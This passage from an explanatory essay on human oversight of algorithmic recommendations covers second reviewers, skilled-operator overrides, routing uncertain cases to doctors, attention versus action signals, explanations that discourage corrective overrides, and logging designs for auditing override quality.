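A second reviewer may add little protection, because people who see the same misleading advice tend to make the same mistakes. If two people each missed half of the bad recommendations and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only a quarter. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow false instructions and to miss events that the automation had not announced. The AI Act nevertheless requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately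 confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. Keeping the second person from seeing the first one's answer should help, though both will still know what the system recommended.

### Limiting overrides to skilled operators

If only some people override well, an organisation could let only those people override. The bail study gives a rough idea of the benefit. Misconduct was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's rate among people released by high-skill judges, 3.5 points above it for low-skill judges and 2.4 points above it overall. These figures imply that high-skill judges handled about a fifth of the cases. If only they could override, and the algorithm decided all the other cases without changing the release rate, overall misconduct would be about 0.3 points below the algorithm's rate. Stopping the other judges'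 overrides would therefore reduce misconduct by 2.7 points, compared with 2.4 points if nobody could override.

Skilled operators are hard to identify. Experience and a law degree did not clearly predict skill among the judges, so a court would need a record of each judge's results. By the usual statistical standards, a hospital would need about 190 overrides to distinguish a doctor whose overrides are right 60% of the time from one at the break-even rate of 50%, and it would have to know whether each override was right. At one override a week, this would take nearly four years. The hospital could instead test doctors on past cases with known answers, some accompanied by wrong advice, though doctors may behave differently in a test.

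### Handing over uncertain cases

Organisations can also choose which cases people review. Suppose software recommends one of two treatments to each of 1,000 patients. It is confident about 800 of them and right for 99% of those, and it is right for 70% of the other 200. A doctor who reviews its advice rejects half the bad recommendations and a tenth of the good ones.

| | Right with no review | Right if the doctor reviews these cases |
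|---|---|---|
| 800 confident cases | 792 | 717 |
| 200 uncertain cases | 140 | 156 |

With no review, 932 patients get the right treatment. If the doctor reviews everyone, the number falls to 873, but if she reviews only the uncertain cases, it rises to 948. She would also have five times as long for each review. The experiment with chest X-rays suggests hiding the software's prediction in the cases it hands over to the doctor, because uncertain predictions made radiologists' answers worse.

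This design depends on the software flagging cases where it might be wrong. The faulty zeros in Allegheny County came with no such flag, and a Patriot computer classified a friendly aircraft as a missile. To find errors that the software did not flag, a hospital would also have to review a random sample of the 800 cases. Doctors also need to be able to reopen a case when they learn something that was not in the record.

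Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which facts a doctor should check. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) treats human judgement as information that an organisation can spend resources to obtain about separate parts of an AI assessment. The aim is to use people where a correction matters most for the final decision. For the man with pneumonia, treatment A led treatment B by five points. Asking about past drug reactions is worth a minute of the doctor's time because the answer could reverse that order. Measuring something that could change his chance on A by only one point is not worth that minute, even if the software's estimate of it is very uncertain, because A would still lead.

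### Telling people where to look

Software can draw attention to a decision without recommending an action. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in chess, where powerful programs can judge the quality of every move. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI tool showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others it only marked the moment as critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

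Showing players the best move improved that move the most, but they then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes one player who "got lazy and just trusted" the signals. Attention signals improved the immediate move less, but they also improved later play. Both kinds of help were better than none. An attention signal gave experts more than 70% of the benefit of a revealed move, while weaker players benefited less from it.

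The experiment shows that good advice can harm later decisions, and that checking only the advised decisions would miss this harm. It does not show whether attention signals help people reject bad advice, because the recommended moves were highly accurate. The harm may also be smaller in radiology than in chess, where moves depend closely on one another, because a radiologist moving to a new patient has less need to remember how she reached her last decision.

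Poulidis and colleagues recommend action signals when speed matters more than reflection, and give collision avoidance as an example. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used in aircraft, gives both attention signals ("traffic, traffic") and action signals ("climb, climb"). If a pilot at Überlingen had received only the attention signal, he would have had to find the other aircraft at night and guess which way it would turn. Hospitals could use attention signals when there is time to think and the doctor is likely to know what to do, though too many would cause alert fatigue.

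### Explanations that discourage overrides

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people detect bad advice by letting them check the reasoning. In a field experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations and made 3,002 decisions. One group worked without AI, another saw an AI recommendation with no explanation, and a third saw a recommendation with a written rationale.

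The AI's explanations made evaluators follow its recommendations more often without improving their decisions. According to the abstract by Lane and colleagues, both groups with AI did better than the group without it. Evaluators seemed to treat a persuasive and consistent story as a sign that the recommendation was right. Some evidence also suggested that the explanations led them to reject unconventional ideas with high potential more often.

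*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article from the technology consultancy Okoone, gives more detail. Four experts decided which proposals deserved to advance. Evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation, with or without an explanation, and 54% of the time when they worked alone. When the AI recommended rejection, an explanation made evaluators more likely to reject proposals that the experts would have kept. Okoone reports that explanations suppressed corrective overrides, which it calls "productive overrides".

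Okoone's account implies that people who saw explanations did no better than people without AI, whereas Lane and colleagues report in their abstract that they did better. The abstract is the better source, but the difference affects what an organisation should do. Removing explanations may be a modest improvement if explained advice is still better than none, but adding them is a serious mistake if they cancel the whole benefit. On either account, an organisation should not expect a fluent rationale to help its staff catch errors.

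The answers treated as correct here were the opinions of four experts, who may themselves have undervalued unusual proposals. A written rationale is also only one type of explanation. If the doctor's software had displayed "no drug reactions on record", she would have known at once that it lacked a decisive fact. Okoone reports that the researchers suggest testing displays that give reasons on both sides or disclose uncertainty.

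### Advice that allows for refusals

Designers can also adapt advice for people who will follow only part of it. London Business School's *The best decisions are not the best advice* describes a model in which advice designed for full compliance can produce worse results than no advice if people comply only some of the time. Suppose software recommends stopping one drug today and starting another tomorrow. If a doctor accepts the first step and rejects the second, the patient gets neither drug. When partial compliance is common, a slightly less effective plan that is safe to abandon halfway may be better advice. After Überlingen, engineers similarly improved how TCAS responds when a crew flies against its instructions.

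### What to log

Operators can work with an algorithm for years without learning whether they should override it. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* describes research by de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, who found that the setting in which people supervise a machine can keep them from learning whether it decides better than they do. For example, a doctor who follows advice to take a biopsy learns whether the patient has cancer. If she rejects the advice and orders no test, she may never find out. She therefore sees the software's false alarms but few of her own missed cancers, and may come to distrust good advice.

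Hospitals need to record more than the overrides themselves. The AI Act's requirement to keep automatically generated logs will help, but those logs may not contain the doctor's reasons or what happened to the patient.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, score and software version that the operator saw | Finding software faults and comparing displayed scores with corrected ones |
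| Whether the operator opened the advice, and her earlier judgement in a sample of cases | Separating influence from agreement |
| The final decision, who made it, and any standing rule that required it | Separating discretionary overrides from policy overrides, and more cautious ones from less cautious ones |
| The main fact behind an override, written down before the outcome | Checking whether it was private information or was already in the score |
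| Outcomes after followed and rejected advice, over the same period | Avoiding conclusions based only on overrides that ended badly |
| A random sample of cases with no alert or a hidden one | Finding omission errors |

Reviewers can then use samples to estimate the quantities in the break-even formula. Suppose a hospital's software makes 10,000 recommendations between two treatments, and doctors override 1,000 of them. Without knowing what the doctors chose, reviewers examine 200 of the overridden cases and 400 of the 9,000 in which doctors followed the software. They find that the doctor was right in 120 of the overridden cases and that the software was wrong in 20 of the others. Applied to all 10,000 recommendations, these rates imply about 600 corrective overrides, 400 mistaken ones and 450 bad recommendations that doctors followed.

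The software was therefore right about 89.5% of the time and the doctors about 91.5%. Doctors rejected about 57% of the bad advice (h) and 4.5% of the good advice (f). If the hospital had reviewed only overrides, it would have learned that they helped but missed the 450 bad recommendations that doctors accepted. The estimates depend on the reviewers being right, and reviewers working from the record can miss what a patient told the doctor. That is one reason to have doctors write down the decisive fact at the time.

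Where it is safe and lawful, an organisation can go further and withhold the advice in a random share of cases, as the researchers in Wisconsin did. This measures what the advice adds to people's decisions, but the result may depend on how many cases include it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who respond more to an algorithm's recommendations when they see them for more of the defendants. If judges behave this way, a trial that shows the advice in half the cases could underestimate its influence when every case has it. A hospital could test for this by showing the advice in a quarter of cases on some randomly chosen wards and three-quarters on others, then checking whether doctors override it at different rates.
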